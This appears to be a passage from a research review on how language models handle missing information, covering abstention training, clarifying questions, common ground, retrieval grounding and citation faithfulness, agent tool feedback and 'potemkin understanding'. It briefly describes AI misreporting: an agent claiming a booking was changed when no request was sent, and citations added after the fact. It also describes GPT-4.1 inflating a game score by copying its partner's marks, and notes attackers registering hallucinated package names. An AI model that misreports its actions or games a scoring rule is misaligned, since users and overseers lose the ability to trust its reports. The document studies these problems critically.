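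In the earlier notation, abstaining now earns 3u + (1 − u) = 1 + 2u, and answering earns 2 + a(1 − u). Abstaining is better when u is greater than (1 + a)/(2 + a), which is about 0.66 for a model that solves 90% of complete problems. Under the reward for final answers alone, abstaining was not better than answering for any value of u.

The training worked, though not equally well for both models:

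| Model and method | Mentions the gap | Abstains | Answers complete questions | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, instruction only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, instruction only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
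| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Both trained models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they mentioned the gap, which is less surprising given that the layout does not let them continue after "UNANSWERABLE". In most of the remaining failures, the model did not detect the gap. Qwen3 detected no more gaps after training than with a plain instruction to check for missing information, and it still answered more than a quarter of the underspecified questions. Responses to underspecified questions did get much shorter, with Qwen3's average falling from 2,839 tokens to 343.

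Gu and colleagues describe the drop in performance on complete questions as mild, but it is probably larger than the last column suggests. The percentages there seem to be based only on the questions a model answered, because one intermediate version of Qwen3 has 89.0% correct while answering just 76.8%. If so, the trained Qwen3 solved about 88% of all complete questions, down from 97.5%, and DeepSeek about 80%, down from 91.8%. If answering an underspecified question is as bad as failing to solve a complete one, Judge-Then-Solve beats the original models only when more than about 15% of questions are underspecified. A medical service might well accept more failures on complete questions, because an unsupported dose is worse than an unnecessary "I can't tell". Each version also comes from a single training run.

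### Rewarding models for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues kept the ordinary reasoning format but penalised whatever came after the gap first appeared in it. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where acc is 1 for a correct answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise. A response that notices the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns 0.92. The untrained models tended to mention the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning, so there was a lot to cut.

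The paper's results section reports that abstention rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the abstract gives 14.7%). Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on complete questions fell by about 3 points. A plain length penalty reduced that accuracy by about 9 points, presumably because hard but complete problems need long reasoning.

Rewarding only correct outcomes, with no length penalty, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so abstaining could earn full marks under every version of the reward. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from rewarding abstention at all, while early stopping probably mainly saved effort. This fits the reward-based explanation fairly well.

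### Answering on a stated assumption

These methods treat abstention as the right response to every underspecified question, but a flat "I can't answer" is often a poor reply. A more useful reply to the dog's owner would be "5 milligrams for each kilogram she weighs, so 50 milligrams if she weighs 10 kilograms". For Jenny, the reply could be "5N/12 − 2, which is 3 if the pizza had 12 slices". Both replies are true whatever the missing number is.

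Researchers differ in how they score such replies. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstention. Gu and colleagues, however, instructed the scoring model used in training to class "a number or formula with variables" as a failure to abstain. A formula for Jenny's pizza could therefore lose the point that a bare refusal would earn, and a model that follows the rule to stop after "UNANSWERABLE" can't go on to work out the formula.

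Defaults also serve people well in many ordinary requests. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models instructions that left out some of 60 plausible requirements, such as starting with a summary or reminding travellers about visas. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. But they guessed format requirements far more often (70.7%) than requirements that applied only in certain conditions (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. The guesses could also change when a model was updated. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, and a developer who hadn't asked for skimmable text would have had no warning.

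Even an unstated assumption does little harm if the user is about to correct it. In simulated conversations where the user revealed one requirement per turn, Kamiński and colleagues found that dialogues with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, because the models revised their answers. But the simulated users kept supplying details whatever the model had said, while a real user who has just received a confidently stated dose may close the chat before giving the remaining details.

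People also make assumptions when information is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that a person asked "Who is the prime minister?" may name their own country's, while models more often estimate a missing number and calculate with it. The person's guess is based on a setting that the questioner probably shares, but an estimate of how many students a typical campus has is weak evidence about the campus in the question.

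As with an unclear reference, whether to guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. A reply that rests on a guess should state the guess where the user will see it. When no guess is good enough, giving a formula that includes the missing value, or a short list of answers for different cases, is often better than abstaining or asking a question.

Stating the assumption helps only a user who can check it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a survey of US federal courts in which omitted material facts were a recurring problem in filings by people without lawyers. People without lawyers often don't know which facts matter. Suppose a tenant asks whether an eviction notice is valid and doesn't mention when it arrived. "Assuming proper service, yes" states an assumption that only a lawyer would recognise as something to check.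 "That depends partly on the day you received it and how it reached you" tells the tenant what to look for.

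## Common ground between a person and a model

A tenant and a model could often fill in the missing facts about an eviction notice in two or three messages, as long as each can tell what the other has understood. People routinely do this without thinking, and psychologists have learned a good deal about how.

### Presenting, accepting and repairing

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discuss a recorded conversation in which a man they call Alan asked a woman they call Barbara whether she and her husband had a car. Barbara replied "have a car?", and she said no only after Alan said "yeah". Alan uttered a question at the start, but he didn't succeed in asking it until Barbara understood him.

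On this account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the *presentation* phase, a speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the *acceptance* phase, the listener gives evidence of understanding it. If something goes wrong, this phase also includes a repair, as when Barbara checked the end of Alan's question.

People in conversation never understand each other perfectly, so they work at it only until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the *grounding criterion*. What the speaker said then becomes part of the pair's common ground, the shared information that Stalnaker used to explain presupposition.

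The criterion is higher when a mistake would have worse consequences. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit makes a number useless. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of Don, who emails a colleague to suggest lunch. Don needs a firm reply before he sets out if he hates waiting alone in restaurants, but much less confirmation if he plans to be at the bar anyway.

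People look for positive evidence that they've been understood, such as an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits what they said, rather than just assuming that silence means understanding. Clark and Brennan call a relevant next turn "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence", because people who have misunderstood a question usually reveal it in their answer. The original reply about the train gives an impression of understanding because it is relevant to the question, but it would be equally relevant whatever the meeting's new time, so it can't reveal a misunderstanding about the time.

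Clark and Brennan also argue that people minimise the total work both parties do. Saying something rough and letting the listener ask about it is often easier than composing a perfect sentence. The user's vague message about the train is therefore normal in conversation, but it relies on a partner who will ask.

### A repaired train exchange

Suppose the model had asked. The exchange might then have gone like this:

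1. **Presentation.** The user writes that the meeting has moved and asks whether to still take the earlier train.
2. **Clarification request.** The model asks when the meeting now starts and which trains the user is choosing between.
3. **Answer.** The user explains that the meeting is at 9:45, and that the 7:42 gets in at 9:00 and the 8:15 at 9:33.
4. **Relevant next turn.** The model recommends the 8:15, because it arrives 12 minutes before the meeting.
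5. **Repair.** The user points out that the office is a 20-minute walk from the station.
6. **Revised answer.** The model recommends the 7:42 instead, which would get the user to the office at 9:20.
7. **Acceptance.** The user thanks the model and confirms the 7:42.

The advice at step 4 is wrong, but the reason given for it reveals the assumption that the walk takes almost no time, so the user can correct that assumption. The final advice is the same as in the original reply, but it now depends on the user's situation. If the office were next to the station, the advice would have been to take the 8:15.

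### What chat logs show

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for such acts in records of real conversations. They sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose | Acts |
|---|---|
| Moving forward | Taking the expected next turn, acknowledging, or following up with a request that builds on the last turn |
| Reducing uncertainty | Clarifying, or "overresponding" with more than the other party reasonably asked for |
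| Dealing with a failure | Repairing the other party's misunderstanding, reformulating one's own request, or restarting the conversation |

The logs came from WildChat (55,344 conversations with OpenAI models), Bing Chat (13,100) and MultiWOZ (490 conversations between two people, one of whom played the assistant). GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns. The percentages below are shares of the user's or assistant's turns:

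| | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant overresponds | 45% | 5% |
| User repairs or reformulates | 23% | 7% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

The paper's headline finding is that models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. That figure compares the models with their own users, who had long and sometimes puzzling replies to ask about. The people playing assistants clarified no more often than the models did, though their conversations covered different tasks. The labels are also rough, since the researchers checked them against 108 messages they had labelled themselves, only seven of which were clarifications. The better evidence of a problem is that users of the models had to repair or reformulate about three times as often.

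Overresponding may save the user from having to write again. Clark and Brennan note that people put more into each turn when changing speakers takes a lot of effort, as it does in typed messages. But the user has to read all the extra words, which a model can produce with almost no effort.

Conversations that had gone wrong once were more likely to go wrong again. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message signalled a failure was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after another such message. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. One misunderstanding may lead to another, or some requests may be difficult throughout, and the logs aren't enough to tell which. But Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to predict trouble from the user's message alone, before any reply. It did somewhat better than chance (an AUROC of 0.61), so at least a little of the trouble comes from the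 request itself.

The RIFTS benchmark consists of 1,740 real prompts selected using these predictions. Some prompts, such as "I need to remove a heart", call for clarification. Others call for a follow-up, and the rest need neither. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23% accuracy. They were right 96% of the time when a prompt needed neither act, but only 2% of the time when it needed one. About 24% of the test prompts needed neither, so a program that never asked anything would have scored about the same as these models.

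The benchmark requires clarifying questions in some debatable cases. One is "What causes tailbone pain?", which many people would be happy to have answered with a list of common causes. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% with a predictor that signaled when to ask, but this method had an advantage because the same kind of predictor was used to select the test prompts.

### Using what the parties have established

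A model can output "Got it, the 7:42" and still give advice about the wrong train an hour later. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) calls this possibility an "illusion of grounding" and argues that a better test of common ground is whether a system can use it later.

The IndiRef benchmark has 400 questions about recorded dialogues from two games. In one game, two players wander through different rooms and try to find each other by describing what they see. In the other, they look for differences between two similar pictures. A typical question is about the colour of the sofa in the second house "that I visited". The dialogue may mention several sofas, so the model has to work out which house was second and who visited it. Replacing "I" with "you" can change the answer.

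People answered 87.5% of the questions correctly in a validation study. None of the five open models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, scored above 50% in every category, even with the whole dialogue as context. The best single result was 58%, on questions that identify things by their location. The models often mixed up what the two speakers had seen.

Long-running assistants can't always keep an entire history in context, so Mohapatra and colleagues also tested shorter records. On location questions in the room game, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46% with the full dialogue, 34% with a summary, and 8% with only the excerpts that a search ranked most similar to the question. A summary may mention the sofa but omit its connection to the second house. Worked examples and advice on distinguishing between the speakers raised the full-dialogue score to 58%, and training on artificial dialogues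 raised it to 66%. The study didn't test much larger models, which would probably do better.

### Finishing the task without common ground

Success at a shared task might seem to show that two parties have understood each other. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, tested this with models that take in both images and text. In their game, each player has three pictures and must find out, by talking, which ones the other player has too. Each model played 50 games of three rounds against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared the results with games between people:

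| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

People used many short turns, and they shortened their descriptions as pictures came up again. Once both players know what "the ice skater" refers to, neither has to describe the picture again. The models mostly gave long descriptions and shortened them less.

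Some of GPT-4.1's seemingly near-human score came from copying. Players mark each of their own pictures as "common" or "different", and in 37% of the rounds both players happened to have the same correct sequence of marks. In those rounds, a player who copied the other's marks would be right without understanding the pictures. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points higher (out of 6) in those rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 higher. When the researchers told the model not to reveal its guesses, its gain in those rounds fell to 0.26.

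These are older models, and they played only against themselves. A human partner might have objected to the long descriptions or noticed the copying.

### Being asked and feeling understood

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's own words into questions and remarks. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled that his secretary knew the program was a machine, but asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. Researchers now call the tendency to read understanding into such a program the *ELIZA effect*.

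Weizenbaum also observed that people feel understood when someone asks them questions they think are relevant. Current assistants increasingly ask such questions before they answer. In *Is That Clear?*, a November study, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how asking first affects the way people treat the answer.

The 180 participants each worked through three of six everyday scenarios: buying earbuds, fitting a smart lock, visiting New York, renting a flat, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Each scenario involved three smaller decisions, each combining a firm requirement with an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to fit it themselves or have someone else do it.

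Half the participants received a reply straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the reply followed their answers. The researchers wrote all the replies in advance, each about 200 words long. Everyone saw one correct reply and two that each broke one requirement. One faulty reply, for instance, recommended a lock that buyers could fit themselves, as required, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by checking the reply against them.

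In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

| | No questions | Two questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing a reply | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | *d* = −0.54 |
| Time on the evaluation page | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | *d* = −0.42 |
| Accepted unchanged, all replies | 46% | 60% | *d* = 0.38 |
| Accepted unchanged, correct replies | 61% | 76% | *p* = .039 |
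| Accepted unchanged, faulty replies | 39% | 52% | *p* = .034 |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | *p* = .020 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | *p* = .043 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | *p* = .009 |
| Named the planted error | 38% | 30% | not significant |

These are small to medium effects. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, review time was 23% shorter with questions than without them. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so participants seem to have judged only that this particular task needed less checking.

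The location of the error also mattered. Among participants who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty reply when the error was in a decision they had been asked about. When the error was elsewhere, 43% did, close to the 39% in the group without questions. The participants who answered questions named the error in 23% of replies when it was in a decision they had been asked about, and in 37% when it was elsewhere.

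### When a good question earns too much credit

The better impression was partly deserved. The questions supplied context that the assistant had lacked, the replies used it, and participants requested changes based on taste less often (11% of replies, down from 19%). But a participant who had chosen to fit the lock had evidence only that the assistant had registered this choice, which did not affect whether the lock would arrive in time. Many participants treated the installation as settled after the exchange had established only one fact about it.

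A clarifying question can therefore supply missing context and also make the model seem to understand more than it does. In the repaired train exchange, the model asks two good questions and uses both answers to recommend the 8:15. The error about the walk is discovered only because the user reads the model's reason and objects. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the questions themselves make users less likely to object.

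However, the results don't show that participants became worse at telling good replies from bad ones. They accepted correct replies more often than faulty ones, by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 points with them. With questions, they accepted both kinds more often, and some of the extra acceptance of faulty replies was probably because those replies fit their preferences better. The drop in named errors, from 38% to 30%, could be due to chance.

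Zheng and colleagues also can't say whether the effect comes from being asked or from receiving a personalised reply, because the two always occurred together. Participants had nothing personal at stake, and the study covered only broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement but only one identified a factual error, so people might miss factual errors with or without questions.

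The largest gap is that the study fixed the share of faulty replies at two in three for both groups, whereas in real use a good question should prevent some errors. If the acceptance rates carried over to real use, users would accept 39% of faulty replies without questions and 52% with them. Questions would then leave users with fewer accepted errors only if they cut the number of faulty replies by more than a quarter (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). Asking for the meeting's new time could easily do that, because almost any advice without it is a guess, but asking whether the user prefers a window seat would not. Nobody has yet measured the acceptance rate and the error rate together, so the net effect of questions on accepted errors is unknown.

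Zheng and colleagues suggest showing users which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions still rest on assumptions, though they did not test this. Weizenbaum tried something similar in 1967 with a later version of ELIZA that could do calculations. When a user asked for the area of a ball, the program stated its assumption that the ball was a circle and asked whether to continue. The user typed "no", and the program proposed a sphere instead. A model that recommends the 8:15 could likewise add that it used the times the user gave but did not allow for the journey from the station.

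## Support from documents, tools and observation

In the repaired train exchange, the user typed in the arrival times, but a system could have looked them up. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. In the engineers' sense, a reply is grounded if those passages support every claim in it.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

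One sentence can mix supported and unsupported claims, so scoring methods usually assess the claims separately. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives the example of FActScore, which splits a text into "atomic" claims and checks each against a source.

Suppose a search returns this notice: "The 7:42 arrives at 9:00. Most trains on this line have a quiet carriage." The model replies that the 7:42 arrives at 9:00, has a quiet carriage, and is usually less crowded than the 8:15.

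| Claim | Relevant part of the notice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 7:42 arrives at 9:00. | The same time | Supported |
| The 7:42 has a quiet carriage. | "Most trains" have one | Stronger than the notice |
| The 7:42 is usually less crowded. | None | Unsupported |

A strict checker gives this reply 1/3, and a lenient one that accepts the quiet carriage gives it 2/3. RAGAS, a common scoring tool, also reports the share of claims that are supported. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a harsher rule that fails the whole reply if any informative claim lacks support. It also disqualifies evasive replies such as "The company faced challenges", which is easy to support but useless to someone who asked why revenue fell.

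Claims like the one about the quiet carriage cause many of the problems in practice. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models three-part questions along with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding a sentence that told them to answer only from the material and admit gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%, respectively. Most of the remaining errors were overstatements, such as a flat "no" based on material stating that many job sites prohibit bots.

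The measured number of overstatements depended on the judging model. When Mohammadi switched to a stronger judge, the share of covered parts with an added or strengthened claim rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama, for the same replies. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, and Mohammadi's own labels matched one judge on only 20 of 30 parts and the other on 22.

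RAGAS gave less than full marks to all 20 replies that Mohammadi tried it on, including five that Mohammadi considered faultless, partly because it treats an admission such as "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A hallucination rate also means very little without its counting rule. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gives a large Qwen model a rate of 0.97% under one rule and 96.0% under another, because the model wrote the longest answers.

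### Supported, true, or about something else

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, states the difference between support and truth formally. Let E be the evidence that a system may use, E* everything that follows from E by permitted reasoning, and K(r) the content of a reply r. The reply is grounded when

K(r) ⊆ E*,

which means that every claim in the reply is in the evidence or follows from it. The formula has no term for the facts, so a checker can apply it without knowing the right answer, but a reply that passes may still be false.

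Karpowicz's main example is the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The system retrieves documents about Australia's population and largest cities, but none about its government. The model answers "Canberra", which is correct but comes from its parameters, so a checker marks it as unsupported. In the opposite case, a document wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. The document fully supports a reply that gives 100°C for the summit of Everest, but the reply is false because water boils there at about 70°C.

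A reply can also be faithful to an accurate document about the wrong thing. If a user is taking a train on Thursday and the search returns the Sunday timetable, every time in the reply may match the timetable but apply to the wrong day. The same can happen with the manual for last year's model of a washing machine. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, mention cases in which a question is about one person and the retrieved text describes another with the same name. Comparing the reply with the text won't reveal the mistake, because the mistake comes from the text.

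Checking support would therefore reject the right answer about Canberra and pass the wrong ones about Everest and the train. It is still useful because it catches invented details and shows the user where to look. But how far a supported answer can be trusted depends on the documents behind it. If a company's documents are accurate 98% of the time but the search finds the right product's document only 90% of the time, replies that always match the retrieved document are right about 88% of the time, and most of the errors come from the search.

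A model that departs from a false document may help the user while failing the test, but departing from it is harder to defend when the user wants to know what the document contains. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet reported only 66.7% of official-sounding documents as written when their claims contradicted its training. This fell to 10.3% when the model reasoned step by step first, often because it treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. A better reply would report the claim accurately and then add that it is probably wrong.

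### Scores on document benchmarks

The FACTS Grounding test gives models documents of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for long answers based only on them. Cheng and colleagues published these results in December 2025, alongside two related tests. In one, models answer short factual questions from memory, and in the other they can use a search engine:

| Model | Documents | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
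| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro was far better than its predecessor at recalling and finding facts, but about five points worse at limiting its answers to the information in a given document. Broad knowledge may make this harder, because it gives the model more outside information to add.

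The margins of error are about two to three points, but they don't include mistakes by the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human raters, who passed 79% of 320 responses. Their published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 failed 115 of these responses, only 46 of which the human raters had also failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the responses that the human raters had failed. The gap between 74% and 36% is probably real, but judging errors could easily produce a gap of a few points.

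Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The second version kept the same prompts but changed the judges and their instructions, so its lower top score doesn't mean models got worse.

More recent models still rely on memory when they are given documents. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on scientific questions with a noisy set of retrieved documents. Both gave highly relevant answers and outscored the team's own pipeline on the official leaderboard, but they did poorly on a faithfulness score based on RAGAS. The low scores alone would be weak evidence, since RAGAS penalises harmless statements. But the team also read records of individual answers and found that GPT-5.5 picked out the relevant documents well and typically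 didn't draw the details of its answers from them.

### When the passages don't settle the question

A passage can be about the right subject and still not contain the answer. Joren and colleagues call a context *sufficient* if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer to the question. Insufficient context is similar to an underspecified question, except that the missing fact may be in another document. Their definition doesn't require the answer to be correct, so the false document about boiling water would count as sufficient for the question about Everest.

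Gemini 1.5 Pro was 93% accurate at judging whether supplied passages contained enough information to answer a question, as tested on 115 examples that people had labelled. Joren and colleagues used it to sort Musique, a standard set of questions, and found that the supplied passages were insufficient for 55.4% of them. Some of the "hallucinations" on such a test therefore occur because a model answers when it should abstain, not because it misreads the passages.

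Adding passages made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop is welcome because the passages answered many of the questions, but it is harmful when they don't contain the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. A page that looked irrelevant might have misled the models less than one that mentions the right names but lacks the answer.

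Models also correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions for which the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the model filled a gap from memory, such as when the passages named the actresses in a television series but not their roles. By Karpowicz's standard, these are more Canberra cases. A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would give none of these correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence. Among the questions the system chose to answer, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%.

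Those models date from 2024, and training could have changed the habit since then. But *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* points out a problem with training that rewards only correct answers and abstaining when the model would otherwise be wrong. The model earns the reward by learning which questions it can answer from memory, regardless of the passages in the prompt, so it may never learn to judge the passages.

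### Whether the answer used the passage it cites

A citation can be correct even if the model made no use of the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document. They use the term *post-rationalization* for cases where the model answers from prior knowledge and then adds a citation that happens to fit. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

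One can look for this by removing the passage and asking again, much as Tong and colleagues deleted keywords from questions. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" and cites a passage that names Canberra as the capital. An altered version of the passage names Sydney instead. Three models could give the same original answer but respond differently to the changes:

| What the answer depends on | Original passage | Passage removed | Passage altered |
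|---|---|---|---|
| The passage | Canberra | Abstains | Sydney |
| Memory | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| The passage if there is one, otherwise memory | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |

Removing the passage can't distinguish the last two rows. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the passage, but it didn't necessarily ignore it. Altering the passage separates the two cases, though a model that still answers "Canberra" might have processed the false passage and correctly rejected it. The result is clearer with a fact the model can't have memorized, such as the time of a private meeting.

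Models can answer many benchmark questions without documents. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, reports that models with no documents answered 34 to 41% of its test questions correctly. A correct answer from the full system is therefore poor evidence that the documents contributed to it.

Whether a model should follow an altered passage depends on the task. Setiawan (2026, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*) replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and put it among four passages that didn't contain the answer. The correct response was to abstain. According to Mohammadi's summary, telling these small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. If a model answers "Sydney" because the altered passage says so, this shows that it uses its sources,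 and also that a bad source will mislead it.

A citation that the model added after writing its answer can still be useful, because the reader can open the document and check the claim. But the reader may wrongly assume that the answer would have changed if the document had said something different. If a clinic changes its opening hours, a model that answers from memory will keep giving the old hours, perhaps with a link to the new page.

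### What tools and sensors add

An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, such as running a search or executing code, and receives the results before it continues. These results can contradict what the model has already produced. Rereading the document about boiling water would only confirm the figure of 100°C, but a thermometer in a pan of it on Everest would read about 70°C.

Code often depends on packages, ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry. Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. An agent that tries to install one normally gets an error, which a model that only writes the code never sees. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages that five models named in their code didn't exist. The best of these models did no better than the best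 one in a 2024 study. The 2026 study tested models without tools, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes an agent would fix.

Each piece of feedback also tests only one thing. A successful installation shows that a package with that name exists, but the package may not do what the code needs. If an attacker has registered the hallucinated name, the agent will successfully install the attacker's software. Similarly, a thermometer lying next to a pan can measure the air temperature accurately without showing how hot the pan is.

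A model that searches more doesn't necessarily answer more accurately. In the FACTS search test, Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% of questions right with an average of 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast got 67.3% right with an average of 4.7.

An agent can consult the right source and still give a wrong answer. Suppose it checks a live departure board for the user's train. It might misread the board and give the departure time as the arrival time. Or the board might be correct when the agent reads it at 6:50, but the railway cancels the train at 7:10, and the agent answers a follow-up question at 7:15 from the old result, which is still in its context. Comparing the reply with the saved result would expose the misreading but not the cancellation, so the agent has to record when it checked and check again before the user acts.

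All of this requires a complete record of what the agent received. *MuninAI* measured the share of claims in each answer that the retrieved passages supported. The two models scored almost the same with a fixed search (0.290 and 0.282) and differed only when each model chose what to read. An earlier run found no difference because the logs left out passages from two stages of the search, so the judge could not confirm claims that rested on them. Even with complete logs, the judge gave no credit for claims that needed two passages together, so the scores probably understate the support.

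A record of what an agent did matters most when the agent reports an action. If it replies "I've moved your reservation to the 7:42" but never sent the request, or the booking system returned an error, the user has no reason to do anything further and may not discover the mistake until they are on the train. The agent's log shows whether it sent the request and what the system returned, but someone has to reopen the booking to confirm that the reservation changed.

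## Tests that tell grounding from coherence

A log can show whether an agent sent a booking request, but most answers come without such a record. Readers tend to rely on the model's explanation instead, because a person who can explain something can usually do it too. Experiments have found that language models often fail at tasks they can explain.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

A teacher can find out whether a student understands haiku by asking for a definition and perhaps a couple of examples. This works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and do so consistently. Somebody who believes the lines have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly.

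Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such a short exam may not work for a model. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text, such as a proposed definition or example, as valid or invalid. Let c be the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that people actually have,

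if f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c.

A person who gets every question in S right must therefore have the correct interpretation. The same is true of a model only if it misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. A model that gets every question in S right but misinterprets the concept has *potemkin understanding*, named after Potemkin villages, which were façades. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced lines that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that they didn't.

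To measure how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 0.55 |
| Generate | Construct a game in which one player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do | 0.40 |
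| Edit | Complete a haiku that is missing a section | 0.40 |

The rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 is no better than guessing between yes and no. The models therefore misclassified just over a quarter of the examples.

The researchers also had models produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o's two responses conflicted in about 32% of cases, and those of the reasoning model o3-mini in less than 2%. In a broader automated test, models generated new questions, answered them and graded the answers, and about 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, but it counts mistakes in grading as well as in answering. In one of their examples, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins but did not agree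 with that answer when grading it, which is only weak evidence that it has an unusual concept of cousins.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap because Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the same tasks. The post also says that doubling the error rates inflates them. It halves the rates for all three tasks, although the paper's table describes doubling only for classification.

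Defining a concept may also be too easy to serve as a keystone. When the researchers required some correct classifications as well, later performance improved only modestly. But their standard for later performance was high, since a model had to get all ten further questions right. A model with a 90% chance on each question would do so only about 35% of the time.

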